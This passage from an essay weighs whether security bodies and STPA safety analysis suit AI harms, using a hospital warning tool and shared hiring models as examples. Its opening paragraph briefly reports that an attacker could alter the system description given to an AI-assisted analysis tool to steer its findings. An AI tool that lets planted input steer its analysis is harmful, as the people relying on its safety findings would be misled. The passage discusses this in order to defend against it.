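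Language models might speed up the analysis, but someone has to check them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool and finds new hazards, including a report that goes out with unresolved errors and an altered system description that steers the analysis. An attacker could alter the description, so AI-assisted safety analysis may need its own threat model.

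Supporters have long said that STPA finds more causes with less effort than older methods. The evidence is still thin, and Leveson herself wrote in 2026 that scientific comparisons with traditional tools "are beginning".

### Secrecy, defence and blame

Even if the method works, security bodies may be the wrong owners for harms like these, partly because of secrecy. Britain's AI Security Institute works with defence and national security partners, and says its work is too sensitive for it to publish its full methods. A patient who wanted to know why a warning tool works less well for women would need much more openness than that.

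When the British institute took its present name, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, issued a statement by its chief AI scientist (Khlaaf, 2025). Khlaaf welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the risks of military AI, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

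In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that company secrecy and military classification together make outside scrutiny harder. They also argue that AI developers use the idea of an arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards, and that weak military standards can later spread to civilian systems such as policing and energy.

They compare this with established safety engineering, in which a safety function has to meet a set failure rate. At the lowest of four levels, it may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed. The imaginary warning tool that misses 20% of arrests would not reach that level. A hospital could still reasonably use it as an extra check, but not to replace nurses' observations. Without an agreed threshold, the developer can decide for itself that 20% is good enough.

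A hospital can borrow a security method without joining a security body, which answers the objection about secrecy. It could publish its list of losses and the tool's results for each group of patients, and keep only its network plans private. But the method doesn't guarantee openness, since a security body, the AI Security Institute, already uses STPA to map the risks of autonomous AI. This is a good reason to leave the warning tool with health authorities, whatever method they use.

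Security work may also encourage people to look for a culprit. One lesson Dobbe takes from Leveson is that "blame is the enemy of safety." After Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, most press coverage focused on the test driver, who had been looking at a phone. US investigators named the driver's behaviour as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers. If a hospital treated every missed warning as possible sabotage, nurses might stop reporting their own mistakes.

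Dobbe proposes a "just culture", in which an organisation keeps accident investigations separate from performance reviews and lets people appeal against its judgements. Healthcare and aviation have used similar ideas to get staff to share information. An owner would still have to explain why nobody had fixed a known problem, but that is different from punishing whoever was on duty.

### Who decides what is fair?

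Suppose that of 1,000 patients with short records, ten will have a cardiac arrest. At its present setting, the tool warns staff about four of them and raises 50 false alarms. At a more sensitive setting, it catches eight but raises 200 false alarms. A security engineer can measure both settings but has no special authority to decide whether four more timely warnings are worth 150 more false alarms, which take nurses away from other patients, because that isn't an engineering question.

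Discrimination raises the same difficulty. DSIT notes that organisations must decide what counts as a fair outcome before they can test for one. The tool could detect the same share of arrests among men and women, or have the same rate of false alarms for each group, but it may not be able to do both.

Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and society decides how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West want civil society, legislatures and courts to help set those limits for AI, though they concede that agreeing on them can take years or decades.

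STPA allows this division of labour because it starts with a list of losses, which people other than engineers can write. A hospital board could work with patients and clinicians to set limits for the warning tool, within equality law, and leave the engineers to meet those limits. So the objection is strong against letting a security team decide what is fair, but much weaker against letting it help with the measurements.

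### Would security teams get worse at security?

People who understand attackers are scarce, and attackers adapt to whatever defenders do. Two of the six causes in the hospital's table involve an attack. If the security team took on all six and divided its time equally, it would spend only a third of its time on attacks. It would also be doing work it had little training for, such as comparing results for men and women.

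But the team does not need to own all six. Young and Leveson designed STPA-Sec for a group that includes security, operations and subject experts. The group could do the first three steps together and then divide up the causes. Some tests could serve everyone. For example, a simulated patient with missing blood results would show how the tool copes with a short record, a broken connection or a deleted file.

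Reporting can work in a similar way. A nurse who sees a strange score should not have to decide whether it is a bug, a bias or an attack before telling anyone. One form could collect all such reports, and trained staff could send each to the right owner. The head of security would still control the network, and the clinical safety lead would still control how the wards use the tool.

With sharing, reports could get lost between the two owners, so somebody has to be responsible for passing them on. Dobbe also notes that people avoid reporting systems when the form is unclear, when nothing happens afterwards, or when they fear someone will use the information against them. The person who receives a hospital's reports should therefore probably not be able to discipline staff.

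### Where the method itself fails

STPA covers only the losses that its users list. The AI Security Institute uses it to study catastrophic failures of control, but bias is outside the institute's remit, so the analysis will not cover biased hiring tools. Starting from losses instead of attackers removes one reason for ignoring discrimination, but it does not change the organisation's other priorities.

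Deciding what counts as a loss is also harder for AI than for aircraft. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, as Rismani and colleagues point out, but people dispute which effects of AI count as harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) starts by listing the people with a stake in the system and what they value, which helps only if the list is complete. An employer that listed only itself, its recruiters and its vendor would identify many losses but miss those that matter to job applicants.

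Official reviews can have the same weakness. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises the first International AI Safety Report for listing risks without discussing how they were chosen or what might be missing. Dobbe also applies this concern to system safety, warning that its methods will always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and proposes giving vulnerable people a say in the design.

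Companies can also go through the steps without becoming safer. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under business pressure, told regulators that a system's performance in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The two versions differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A hospital could likewise complete every table but give its clinical safety lead no power to switch the tool off.

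Structural harm is the hardest case, because STPA depends on finding someone who controls the process. Suppose again that five employers use one hiring model and reject the same applicants. Each employer can fully diagram its own hiring, but none of the five diagrams will show the harm. Nobody currently meets all four of Dobbe's conditions for a controller, which here would be a goal for the whole market, the power to change what all five employers do, information about whom they all reject, and an understanding of how their decisions combine.

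An analyst could draw the missing controller as an empty box above the five employers and list the powers and data it would need. A legislature could use that list to design a regulator, but the analysis cannot create one.
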